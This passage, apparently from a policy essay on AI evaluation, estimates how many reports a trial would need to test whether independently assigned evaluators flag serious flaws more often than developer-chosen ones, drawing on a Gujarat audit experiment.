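The smaller the effect of independent assignment, the more reports a trial would need to detect it. Suppose evaluators chosen by developers omit or soften a serious flaw in 30% of reports. The Gujarat package cut false reports by 80%. If independent assignment did the same here, the rate would fall to 6%, and a trial with about 36 reports in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it only halved the rate, to 15%, the trial would need about 118 reports in each group for the same chance. These figures assume that every report is independent, so a trial with only a few evaluators writing many reports each would need more.

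Too few frontier AI systems are released each year for a trial of that size to rely on new releases. Most of the assessments would have to use older or smaller models, with real future contracts as the reward. A further version could vary who pays as well as who chooses, to help separate two influences that the Gujarat experiment changed together. But it would roughly double the number of reports needed, leaving the evaluators who wrote them less time for unreleased models.
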